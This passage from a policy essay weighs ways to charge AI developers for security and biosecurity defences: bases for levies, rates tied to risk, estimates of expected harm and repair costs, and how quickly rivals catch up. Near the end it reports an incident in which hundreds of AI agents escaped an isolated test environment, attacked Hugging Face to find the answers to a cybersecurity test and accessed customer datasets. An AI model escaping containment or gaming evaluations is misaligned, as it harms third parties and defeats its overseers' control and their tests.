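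Supporters of public funding often compare resilience to flood defence, but the comparison can also be used to argue for charging AI developers. Although nobody causes the rain, a builder who paves over a marsh sends more water downhill, and the town below can fairly ask that builder to help pay for the drains.

Public funding also benefits the companies that would otherwise pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on technology policy, organised a letter asking for larger appropriations for CAISI's parent agency, and AI companies were among those that signed it. Many of the other signatories were advocacy groups and academic institutions that wouldn't have to pay a levy, so self-interest doesn't explain the whole coalition.

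### Taxing AI profits like any others

An intermediate view would have the public pay for defence while AI companies pay ordinary taxes on their profits, with no special charges or relief. If AI made these companies very rich, their taxes would help fund defence along with other public spending. Faivre and Cen include corporate income tax among the possible instruments for AI, alongside more radical ones such as Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public wealth fund started with a one-time tax on AI companies' stock.

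Taxing company profits answers much of the complaint about fairness, and it avoids the need to define an AI company or trace an attack. It also deals with the mismatch between revenue and need, because the money goes into the general budget. The difficulty is timing, since OpenAI and Anthropic both reported operating losses in their latest quarters, and a company without taxable profits pays no such tax, however much its models cost other people.

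The delay could last for years. The US corporate tax rate is 21%, and a company can generally use past losses to offset up to 80% of a later year's taxable income. A developer that had built up $60 billion of tax losses and then made $20 billion in a year could deduct $16 billion and pay $840 million in tax instead of $4.2 billion. The government can cover the gap with borrowing or other taxes, as it does for many public investments, but taxpayers then bear the risk that the profits never come.

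An ordinary profits tax would also do little to make developers more careful, so a government that chose this approach would still need regulation or liability.

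## What to charge: compute, tokens, revenue, capability or equity

A developer with no taxable profit still trains models, sells access to them and spends heavily on research. A government could charge it for any of these, charge it for what its models can do, or take shares in the company. This choice determines which developers pay most of the bill and what they will do to reduce it.

A good base for a charge rises with the danger a developer creates, and an auditor can check it. According to Faivre and Cen, a corrective charge can change a developer's conduct only if the developer can reduce the base. Developers should be able to do that by making their models safer, but not by moving a training run abroad. The base also shouldn't penalize safety work. A charge on all computing, for example, would make a developer pay more for testing its models thoroughly.

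### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. Lawmakers already use it as a rough sign of a model's abilities. SB 1047, a California safety bill that failed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A levy could charge the developer a fixed amount per operation. Cloud companies could help check the total. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out that these companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether it is for training. They regard a compute tax as one of the most serious alternatives to the token tax they propose.

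Training compute has become a worse measure of a model's capability since lawmakers began using it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which performs better when it has more computing time for each answer. A charge on training compute would miss that extra computing. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below California's threshold.

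It is also unclear which computing to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to produce artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarts. They are discussing a threshold for regulation, where these questions matter only to companies near the threshold, but under a levy they would affect every bill. At $10 million per 10^25 operations, a developer would owe $200 million for a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. If it had used another 5 × 10^25 to produce training data, counting them would add $50 million.

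A developer could avoid the charge by training in another country. If the charge applied only to rented computing, a developer could also avoid it by building its own data centres, so Faivre and Cen suggest a per-unit charge that covers a company's own machines too.

### Tokens

Most developers bill business customers by the token, so a charge on tokens would fall on a model's use instead of its training. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose one mainly to replace the wage taxes that governments would lose if AI took over people's work. Developers would owe a percentage of their token sales. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Developers with revenue below a set amount would also be exempt. The money would go to the customer's country, wherever the servers are.

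The cloud company that runs the model would act as inspector, in up to three steps:

1. It compares the developer's reported token count with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If it can't confirm the count, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
3. If that fails too, outside auditors examine how the model produces its answers.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two steps, so an audit today would need the third step, which exposes trade secrets. A developer can divide the same text into tokens in several ways and report the lowest count. It can also hide the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Some developers are also cloud companies, so Google, for instance, would be inspecting itself.

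Much of this work may be unnecessary, because the proposed tax is a percentage of the customer's bill. A tax office could check it against invoices and payments, as it does a sales tax. Counting tokens becomes essential only if the government charges a fixed amount per token. It would then need different rates for different languages, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

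The larger gap is that a company running an open-weight model on its own machines receives no bill. Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and into hardware that reports how its owner uses it. Either would require far more surveillance than an ordinary tax.

Tokens are a reasonable measure of how much work AI does, so they suit a tax meant to replace taxes on wages. They measure danger poorly, because a law firm summarising old contracts may use a thousand times as many tokens as an intruder looking for one weakness in a hospital's network.

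### Electricity and Kelly's fund

A levy can work well when its base matches the cost it covers, as electricity shows. In March 2026 Senator Mark Kelly described his proposed AI Horizon Fund at an event recorded in Brookings' *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026). AI companies, data-centre companies and businesses that benefit from AI would pay into the fund, though Kelly didn't specify a base or rate. Much of the money would go towards power lines and generation, so that households don't pay for them through higher bills. Kelly said that the two utilities around Phoenix supply about eight gigawatts each, and that companies hoping to move there want another eight from each. The wider plan also covers training for workers.

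A charge per kilowatt-hour would be easy to defend as a way to cover data centres' costs to the grid, because utilities already meter the electricity and those costs rise with use. Virginia lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The same charge would be a weak way to discourage cyberattacks, because a data centre doesn't use more power when its customers are criminals. It could still raise money for defence, with the usual risk that companies would move their computing elsewhere.

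### Revenue and research spending

Revenue is the easiest base to audit, since companies already keep accounts and customers keep receipts. Friedman's liability pool would use it as one of three measures of risk, and several European countries already tax the digital sales of large technology companies. Revenue is also harder to move than profit, because a country can tax sales to its own customers even if the developer records its profits elsewhere, such as in Ireland. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes higher tax rates for the most profitable companies, but cites estimates that companies shift about 40% of global corporate profits offshore.

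A tax on AI revenue is difficult to apply because someone must decide which revenue comes from AI. A company could add a model to its office software, raise the price of the whole package and report no AI sales. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, suggest making large customers report what they spend on AI, because people comply better with a tax when someone else reports the transaction. Faivre and Cen would have the government tax a product as AI if the company markets it as AI, which would also discourage companies from exaggerating their use of AI.

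A levy on revenue would neither penalize nor reward safety work. A company earning $10 billion from transcribing meetings would pay as much as one earning $10 billion from models that can break into networks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan favour using research spending to trigger regulation, not to set a levy. Their example would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Start-ups would be exempt. They argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, so the law would need fewer updates. A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts can already treat related companies as one, and the trick would be obvious with so few companies involved.

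A levy charged on research spending would also tax safety research, a problem that doesn't arise if research spending only determines which companies must pay. A 2% charge on a $10 billion research budget that included $500 million of safety work would add $10 million to the cost of that work. Exempting safety work would fix this, but it would also encourage the company to label more of its ordinary research as safety.

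### Training data

In a paper for a hackathon on AI governance, Sammet and Wale proposed a tax on training data to slow the development of general-purpose AI, not to pay for defences. In the simplest version, the fee is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) multiplied by the bytes of data and a fixed price. They set the price so that the developer of a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would owe $1 billion, about 200 times their figure for the cost of training it. A tax that large might lead a frontier developer to abandon the project. At the same price, a medical researcher training a model with 10 million parameters on 10 gigabytes of data would owe about $13.

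Inspectors would use chip logs to check how much data a developer trained on. A developer could respond by training on less but better data, and the resulting model might be just as dangerous.

Other proposals would charge for data to pay the people who created it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz doubt that this would work, because much of the data comes from ordinary people's posts and nobody has a register of who wrote them. They also describe a royalty that Congress put on digital audio recorders and blank digital tapes in 1992. It now pays rights holders less than $1 million a year, because hardly anyone buys those products and the law doesn't cover computers. Any charge tied to one technology, such as a levy on training compute or tokens, could lose its revenue in the same way if developers changed their methods.

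### Shares in the company

A government can also collect a tax in shares, which a company can issue even when it has no profit. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a June 2026 proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, would make covered companies issue new shares to the Treasury until it owned half of all outstanding shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so an investor who had owned 10% would own 5%. If the company later gave employees 10 million new shares, it would owe the Treasury another 10 million.

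The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The bill treats companies under common ownership as one, which makes it harder to avoid the tax by splitting up.

Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's value, less its running costs, on direct payments to Americans and on needs such as health care and housing. The bill does not list cyber defence or pandemic preparation among the fund's purposes. If the covered companies were worth $200 billion, the Treasury's half would support up to $5 billion a year. But the bill bars any payment that would force the fund to sell its shares. Companies that are losing money seldom pay dividends, so the fund might have little cash to distribute for years.

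The tax would take half of a company's shares whether the company is careful or reckless, so the tax itself gives no reason for care. Any effect on safety would come from public ownership. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose directors, who could put public safety ahead of profit. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who proposed a smaller one-time tax in shares in 2025, argue that an owner sees information directly and can act before harm occurs, while a regulator usually reacts afterwards. They would keep the public's stake too small to control the company. They also expect investors to challenge such a tax as an unconstitutional taking of property. They respond that new shares dilute the old ones without confiscating them, but no court has ruled on the question.

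Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders share Senator Bernie Sanders's aims but think public ownership would work against them. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, warns that a government with a large stake in AI companies might relax regulation or suppress competition to raise their value. They cite Norway, whose stakes in oil companies have, in their view, held back its action on climate change. They would rather tax tokens or data centres' energy use, and have governments build public AI models. Their objection is especially serious for a fund meant to pay for safety, because a strict rule that delayed a dangerous release would also reduce the fund's income.

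### Charging for dangerous capability

Tested capability reflects a model's danger more directly than the other bases do. An evaluator could give each model a fixed set of tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and the developer would pay more for a higher score. Faivre and Cen suggest the reverse, credits for safety, but developers could learn to game either kind of test.

Much of what the public knows about dangerous AI abilities comes from developers' own tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding danger brought a developer under regulation, the developer would have an incentive not to look for it or disclose it. A charge triggered by such findings would have the same effect.

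Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. A proper test costs $5 million, and a positive result brings a charge of $200 million. Testing then costs the developer $65 million more on average than not testing. The government could reverse this incentive by charging $200 million for any untested model. Testing would now save $135 million on average, so the developer would test. But it would prefer a poor test, because one that missed half of the dangerous models would save it another $30 million on average.

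Somebody other than the developer could run the capability tests. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, and a levy could pay for more of this work. But the developer would still know its model better than the examiner, and a charge based on capability would give it less reason to point out an ability that the examiner had missed. Abilities are also hardest to assess while a model is still in training, which is when Ball and Ramakrishnan expect many dangerous properties to appear. A government that relies on developers to disclose what they know might therefore do better to charge for something else and make disclosure a separate legal duty.

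### Rates that rise with risk

Charges for bank deposit insurance combine an easily measured base with a judgement about risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors of failed American banks from a fund that banks pay into. By law, its charges must reflect how likely a bank is to cause the fund a loss, how large the loss would probably be and how much money the fund needs, according to an FDIC notice.

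The FDIC charges each bank a base multiplied by a rate. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the base has depended on the bank's assets rather than its deposits (Federal Financial Analytics, 2022). The rate starts between 5 and 32 basis points, or hundredths of 1% (FDIC, 2024). It can fall if the bank has issued unsecured debt, because the holders of that debt take losses before the FDIC's insurance fund does. It can rise if a large bank relies on deposits from brokers. After these adjustments, an established large bank pays between 2.5 and 42 basis points a year, or $25 million to $420 million on a base of $100 billion.

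The FDIC sets a bank's rate partly on supervisors' ratings and partly on financial ratios, according to its 2011 description of the method. Under a 2026 proposal, a large bank could also earn a discount of up to 1 basis point by showing that the FDIC could take it over smoothly if it failed, according to Compliance Alliance's *Summary of Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026). For a bank with a $100 billion assessment base, the discount would be worth up to $10 million.

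An AI levy could copy this design by charging a percentage of revenue that varies with risk. A developer might pay more if it sold access to a model with strong hacking abilities without checking its customers, and less if it protected its models well against theft. Safety work would then reduce the bill. Among the simple bases, only capability allows this, and only in some cases. But the FDIC can check its ratings against a long record of bank failures, while an AI examiner would have no comparable record. Developers would also dispute ratings that raised their bills.

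### One bill under four bases

Three hypothetical developers must share a $1 billion bill. Alder is a frontier lab with closed models. Birch is a large company that earns a lot from older models. Cedar publishes capable open-weight models and has little revenue. The table shows what each would pay, with its share of the base in brackets.

| Base and industry total | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
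| Training compute, 100 units | $600 million (60) | $150 million (15) | $250 million (25) |
| Tokens sold, 1,000 trillion | $300 million (300) | $650 million (650) | $50 million (50) |
| AI revenue, $100 billion | $380 million ($38 billion) | $600 million ($60 billion) | $20 million ($2 billion) |
| Tested capability, 100 points | $500 million (50) | $100 million (10) | $400 million (40) |

Cedar's bill varies most, from 1% of its revenue to 20%. Under a charge on tokens or revenue, it could cut the bill almost to nothing by closing its paid service and letting other companies run its models, though the models would spread just as widely. Under a charge on capability, it would have few honest ways to lower the bill, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. It might hold back its most dangerous model, which could be what the government wants, or it might move abroad.

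Alder would respond to a compute charge by training smaller models and running them for longer on each answer. If the government charged for capability, Alder would ask for tests with its safeguards switched on, which would give it a good reason to improve those safeguards. Birch would fight hardest against a charge on revenue or tokens. It could hide AI revenue inside its office software, or change how its models divide text so that the same answer used fewer tokens. A capability charge would cost Birch little, but it might respond by selling older models for longer.

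Because the total is fixed, the other companies must pay whatever one company avoids. If Birch hid half of its AI revenue, its bill would fall from $600 million to about $429 million, and Alder's would rise from $380 million to about $543 million. Alder would therefore have a strong reason to report Birch to the tax office.

Adding risk ratings like the FDIC's would still leave Cedar paying little. Suppose examiners judged each dollar of Alder's revenue three times as risky as a dollar of Birch's, and each dollar of Cedar's four times as risky as Birch's. Alder would pay about $626 million, Birch $330 million and Cedar only $44 million, because Cedar's revenue is so small. Charging each company by the average of its revenue share and its capability share would cost Cedar $210 million, Alder $440 million and Birch $350 million. That reflects Cedar's risk better, but it takes more than a tenth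 of Cedar's revenue and again depends on honest testing.

### What evidence would favour one base

The most useful evidence would be a record of which models were used in attacks. If attacks were concentrated among the models with the highest test scores, even when few people used them, that would support charging for capability. If attacks rose in proportion to a model's use, that would favor charging for tokens. If most attackers used cheap models well behind the frontier, as British officials' account of recent attacks suggests, a charge on the largest training runs or research budgets would miss many of the models attackers use. How much the original developer should pay when others copy or modify its model is a separate question.

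A government could run trials to settle some of the practical doubts sooner. It could send a known number of tokens through a cloud service and check whether auditors counted them correctly. It could also have two teams test the same models independently. If the teams often disagreed about which models were dangerous, a charge of hundreds of millions of dollars should not depend on their scores.

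For now, revenue is the most practical base for recovering costs, because tax offices already know how to check it and it gives developers no reason to avoid safety tests, but it is a poor base for making them more careful. To justify adding risk ratings, examiners would need to show that developers they rated as safer went on to have fewer serious incidents for the same amount of use.

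## How much to charge

A government can decide how much money to raise by estimating the harm AI is likely to do, the cost of defending against that harm, the harm from each extra unit of use, or what developers can afford. With plausible inputs, these methods give yearly totals from about $100 million to hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Expected harm

Expected harm is the rise in the yearly probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage the disaster would do:

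*H* = Δ*p* × *D*

The charge should cover only the risk that AI adds, because there would be epidemics and cyberattacks without it. For biology, the probabilities have to come from forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and skilled forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when respondents imagined a trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed three laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus, against 5% of novices without it. That is a rise of 0.4 percentage points, so with damage of $1 trillion the charge would be $4 billion a year.

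| Rise in yearly probability | Damage of $1 trillion | Damage of $16 trillion, as from COVID-19 in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 points | $400 million | $6.4 billion |
| 0.4 points | $4 billion | $64 billion |
| 4 points | $40 billion | $640 billion |

If the probability estimate is off by a factor of ten, the charge is too, and errors of that size are quite possible. A quarter of respondents put the original risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap.

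The rise might also be zero. In the real trial, which used models from mid-2025, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in an earlier survey, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert expected the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic to rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. On those figures the charge would be $12 billion, so its size depends heavily on whether an AI that does well in a written test can help a novice in the laboratory.

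### The cost of the defences

A government could instead add up the price of the defences it wants:

*C* = the sum of (number of tasks × cost per task)

*Patching ~All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software?*, a post by Niplav on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the cost of having AI find and fix most vulnerabilities in free software. It multiplies the number of tokens needed by their price. Niplav started with the price of a cheap model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, and assumed that a model good enough for the work would cost more. An AI model drafted the calculation in Squiggle, a programming language in which each input can be a range instead of a single number, and Niplav adjusted it.

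The median result was about $1.9 billion. Niplav gave a 5% chance that the cost would be below $31 million and a 5% chance that it would exceed $168 billion, about 5,400 times as much. Multiplying guesses together widens the range quickly. Four independent inputs that might each be eight or nine times too high or too low would be enough to produce a range this wide.

The average of Niplav's possible results is about $140 billion because a few enormous ones pull it up. A government that budgeted for the average would collect 74 times as much as one that budgeted for the median.

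Scanning prices from 2026 help explain the range. The Internet Governance Project reports that Anthropic spent under $20,000 scanning OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and roughly $10,000 on the video software FFmpeg. At $10,000 to $20,000 each, scanning 1,000 projects would cost $10 million to $20 million, and scanning 100,000 would cost $1 billion to $2 billion. Geer (2019) put the number of packages in the six largest collections of free software at 1.75 million. Scanning them all at the same price would cost $17.5 billion to $35 billion, although most are much smaller than OpenBSD. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which software counts as "security-relevant".

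One scan for flaws may not be enough. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026), the writer Drew Breunig points out that Mythos Preview did better in a British government test the more tokens the testers paid for, and concludes that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. If so, the cost of defence depends partly on attackers' budgets and has no fixed upper limit.

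Niplav thought the estimate was too low because it leaves out the people who would supervise the work and review the repairs. A commenter on the post doubted that the work would be worth the money, since curl had only 18 published vulnerabilities in 2024. By early November 2026, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 that year.

### Counting the serious flaws

A narrower estimate can start from flaws already found. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by May the company had scanned more than 1,000 free-software projects and found 6,202 flaws that its model rated serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,094 as serious. If reviewers confirm the rest at the same rate, there will be nearly 3,900 serious flaws to fix.

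| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws to repair | 3,900 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| Hours of work per repair | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| Labour cost per hour | $100 | $150 | $250 |
| Suspected flaws to check | 6,202 | 6,202 | 6,202 |
| Hours per check | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost of scanning 1,000 projects | $10 million | $15 million | $20 million |
| **Total** | **$14 million** | **$39 million** | **$101 million** |

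The hours per repair are the weakest assumption. Anthropic found that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but a maintainer doesn't spend all of that time working on it. The highest figure, 80 hours, assumes one person works on the repair full-time for those two weeks, and the two lower figures are guesses. The hourly rates and the time per check are ranges that Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, used to illustrate the cost of checking reports, and they did not measure either. Checking affects the total less than repair does. Even at ten hours per check, the central estimate would rise by only about $8 million.

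AI-written repairs could reduce the labour but probably not eliminate it. The Internet Governance Project describes a test on 63 real crashes in which the best AI systems wrote correct repairs for about 71%. Around 20% of their repairs passed every automated check but were still wrong, so someone who knows the program would have to find the bad ones.

The total also depends on which flaws the government pays to fix. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 37,966 suspected flaws of all severities, and outside reviewers had confirmed 94.2% of those they checked (Anthropic, 2026). If that rate held for the rest, repairing all the real flaws would cost about $215 million at the central estimate of $6,000 each, compared with $23 million for the 3,900 serious ones.

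A much larger omission is the cost of installing the repairs. If 100,000 organisations each spent one hour and $100 installing a single repair that cost $6,000 to write, they would spend $10 million in total. A levy that covered installation would have to be many times larger than one that paid only maintainers. The estimate also leaves out commercial software and any flaws that later scans find.

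Biological defences need their own budget. The early-warning system for new pathogens that Fist and colleagues recommend would cost $80 million a year. Adding this to the central software estimate gives $119 million. The $147 million of voluntary cash from 2026 would cover that total, but without the OpenAI Foundation's grants only $16.5 million would remain, or 14% of what is needed.

The $119 million pays for two defences out of many. It includes no money for hospital backups or DNA screening, and nobody has shown that the two defences it funds would prevent most of the harm. It is therefore better to treat the sum as a first instalment.

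### A price per unit

For a corrective charge, the government sets a price instead of a total, equal to the marginal harm from one more unit of use:

*t* = Δ*H* ÷ Δ*Q*

Suppose developers sell 1,000 trillion tokens a year, and selling another 10 trillion would add $20 million of expected harm. A charge equal to that harm would be $2 per million tokens. It would raise $2 billion a year if sales stayed the same, and less if customers cut back. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the harm done by an extra token.

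The marginal harm could be very different from the average. If AI did $4 billion of harm a year in this example, the average would be $4 per million tokens, twice the marginal figure. This might happen if most of the danger comes from releasing a model at all. Once a criminal group has access, selling more tokens to accountants adds almost nothing to the risk. A charge based on the average would then discourage harmless use, while one based on marginal harm would not raise enough to cover the damage.

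A uniform charge per token would also raise the price of cheap models by a larger percentage. Pesoli and colleagues list Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million tokens read, so a $2 charge would triple its price. The same charge would add only 8% to the price of Mythos Preview, which is $25 per million. That is the wrong way round if the stronger model is more dangerous per token.

### A share of revenue

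A charge based on ability to pay is a percentage of what developers earn:

*A* = *s* × *R*

Anthropic and OpenAI have combined revenue of about $118 billion a year at recent rates, so a 1% levy would raise about $1.18 billion a year. This is the simplest of the four calculations, but it isn't based on harm or on what defenders need. Choosing 1% rather than 0.1% or 5% would still need a justification.

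At its latest quarterly rate, OpenAI's operating loss is larger than its revenue, and a 1% charge would add $500 million a year to that loss. OpenAI could probably raise that from investors, as it does to cover its other losses, but a 10% charge would add $5 billion a year, which would be harder to raise.

Governments may also struggle to forecast how much a charge on revenue will raise. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November was 20% below what the company had hoped for, according to a source that Landymore cites. A government that had budgeted on the hoped-for figure would have expected about $625 million from a 1% charge and received $500 million.

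### Why the totals are so far apart

| How the government sets the total | Yearly charge | Share of the two companies' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate for software repairs and outbreak warning | $119 million | 0.1% |
| Niplav's median, spent in one year | $1.9 billion | 1.6% |
| Expected harm from outbreaks, with a rise of 0.4 points | $4 billion | 3.4% |
| The same with a rise of 4 points | $40 billion | 34% |
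| Niplav's 95th percentile, spent in one year | $168 billion | 142% |
| Expected harm with a rise of 4 points and damage like COVID-19's | $640 billion | 542% |

Damage can exceed an industry's worth because it falls on the whole economy, while a company earns only what its customers pay. COVID-19 cost the United States about ten times Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at its stock-market debut. Estimated losses are even larger when they include human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a government acting for everyone's benefit would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to remove a 1% risk of catastrophe from AI, assuming that AI would otherwise make the economy grow by 30% a year. Ten per cent of the world's household spending is roughly $6 trillion, about 50 times the two companies' revenue. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites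 a lower estimate by the economist Charles Jones of at least 1% of GDP, or about $300 billion a year for the United States.

These figures estimate what safety would be worth to society, but a defence can cost far less than that. Repairing a software library that a million companies use takes no more work than repairing one that ten companies use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts considered a world where AI let half of non-experts make influenza. The median expert thought that stronger safeguards on models, together with compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers, would cut the yearly risk of an epidemic in that world from 1.25% to 0.4%. If an epidemic did $1 trillion of damage, that reduction would be worth $8.5 billion a year, whatever the measures cost.

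The amount worth spending on defence also has a limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's 2002 finding that, under broad assumptions, an organisation should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on information security, because each further dollar of protection achieves less. If the same limit applied to outbreaks, an expected harm of $4 billion would justify spending at most $1.5 billion on defences. The $80 million warning system costs about a twentieth of that. This is only a rough guide, because Gordon and Loeb were studying computer security in a single organisation.

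A charge meant to recover costs should start from the price of the defences, with expected harm used to check whether they are worth buying. Charging $40 billion to pay for $119 million of work would leave the government with money it had no plan to spend. A corrective charge should account for the harm that the defences fail to stop, even if some of them are cheap. A charge larger than the industry's revenue would come close to a ban. That might be right if the harm were so large, but if the estimated probability were ten times too high, the charge could close an industry that does more good than harm.

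### Changing the charge as costs become known

With estimates this uncertain, the rule for revising a levy may matter more than its first rate. A government could reassess the charge every year and aim to keep a reserve:

*next year's charge = expected spending + target reserve − money already in the fund*

Suppose a new fund expects to spend $120 million and wants a reserve of half that amount. It charges $180 million in the first year. If defenders spend only $90 million, the fund has $90 million left. If it expects to spend $150 million the next year, it needs $225 million including the reserve, so it charges $135 million. If it expects to spend only $40 million, it needs $60 million, so it charges nothing and refunds $30 million. Before cutting the charge, officials would need to know whether money was left over because the work cost less than expected or because maintainers had no time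 to do it.

American bank deposit insurance already works similarly. The FDIC's fund must hold at least 1.35% of the deposits it insures. If it falls short, the FDIC must adopt a plan that would normally restore it within eight years. The FDIC also has a long-term target of 2%, above which banks pay lower rates. The fund fell below the minimum in 2020, when deposits grew rapidly during the pandemic. The FDIC raised its rates by two hundredths of a percentage point in 2023, and the fund was back above the minimum by mid-2025.

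The FDIC has also revised a charge for a single event. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, it set out to recover an estimated $16.3 billion from other banks over eight quarters. Its rule let it stop early if the losses were smaller and collect more if they were larger. The estimate rose above $20 billion and later fell. In December 2025 the FDIC reduced the last scheduled payment and arranged to credit banks for any excess over its losses.

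An AI levy would need to adjust faster than the deposit insurance fund, which took about five years to recover. Anthropic's count of suspected flaws in free software rose by 65% between May and early November 2026. Reviewing the charge twice a year would help the levy keep up, but would make it harder for developers to plan. Capping how much the charge could rise at each review would make planning easier, but could leave the fund short.

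These rules suit cost recovery. A corrective charge should change when the estimate of harm changes, and should not fall just because the fund is full. If a government refunded a corrective charge in proportion to what each developer had paid, it would cancel part of the incentive.

### Data that would narrow the range

The easiest improvement would be to record how long repairs take. In the estimate for 3,900 flaws, repair labour costs between $3.9 million and $78 million, depending entirely on the assumed hours and wages. Pesoli and colleagues ask anyone who runs a large AI scan to publish the hours people spend checking findings and reviewing repairs, along with the cost of runs that find nothing. Anthropic already publishes the number of flaws at each stage, but its dashboard does not show hours. A few hundred maintainers logging their time for a month could supply much of the missing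 data.

A government would also have to publish a list of the software it intended to protect. Otherwise, one estimate could cover 1,000 projects and another more than a million, so the two could differ a thousandfold.

Expected harm will stay uncertain for longer, though research can reduce some of the disagreement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes asking experts for a best guess and a range for how much AI changes individual parts of an attack. That would show which guesses affect the total most, and trials could then test some of them. Forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together after Parry and colleagues showed them the results of the laboratory trial and one another's answers. Repeating the trial with current models would show whether the 0.4-point rise behind the $4 billion charge is still hypothetical.

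## Who caused the cost when capabilities spread

Even a government that knew how much to collect in total would have to decide which developers should pay. Several companies reach the same level of capability within months of each other, others copy their methods, and an attacker can use whichever model is cheapest or easiest to get. A hospital that buys better defences is usually preparing for attacks that could use any of these models.

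### How quickly rivals catch up

The best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of leading open-weight models on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the open-weight leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average gap since January at four months.

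The gap in cybersecurity is wider. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two earlier open-weight models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

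Competing closed models can be even closer to each other. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. By October the two companies' best models were tied at 171 on Epoch AI's index. A rule that charged the first developer to reach a capability would often depend on a gap of a few weeks. Public release dates might not show who was first because, as Raschka notes, a lab may have reached the same score earlier with a private model.

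### A break-in with one source

Sometimes it is clear who caused the cost. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint. They had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. Hugging Face found that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never meant to release. The incident did not involve customer misuse or a rival's model.

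California sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation in November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, and to fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $3.5 million.

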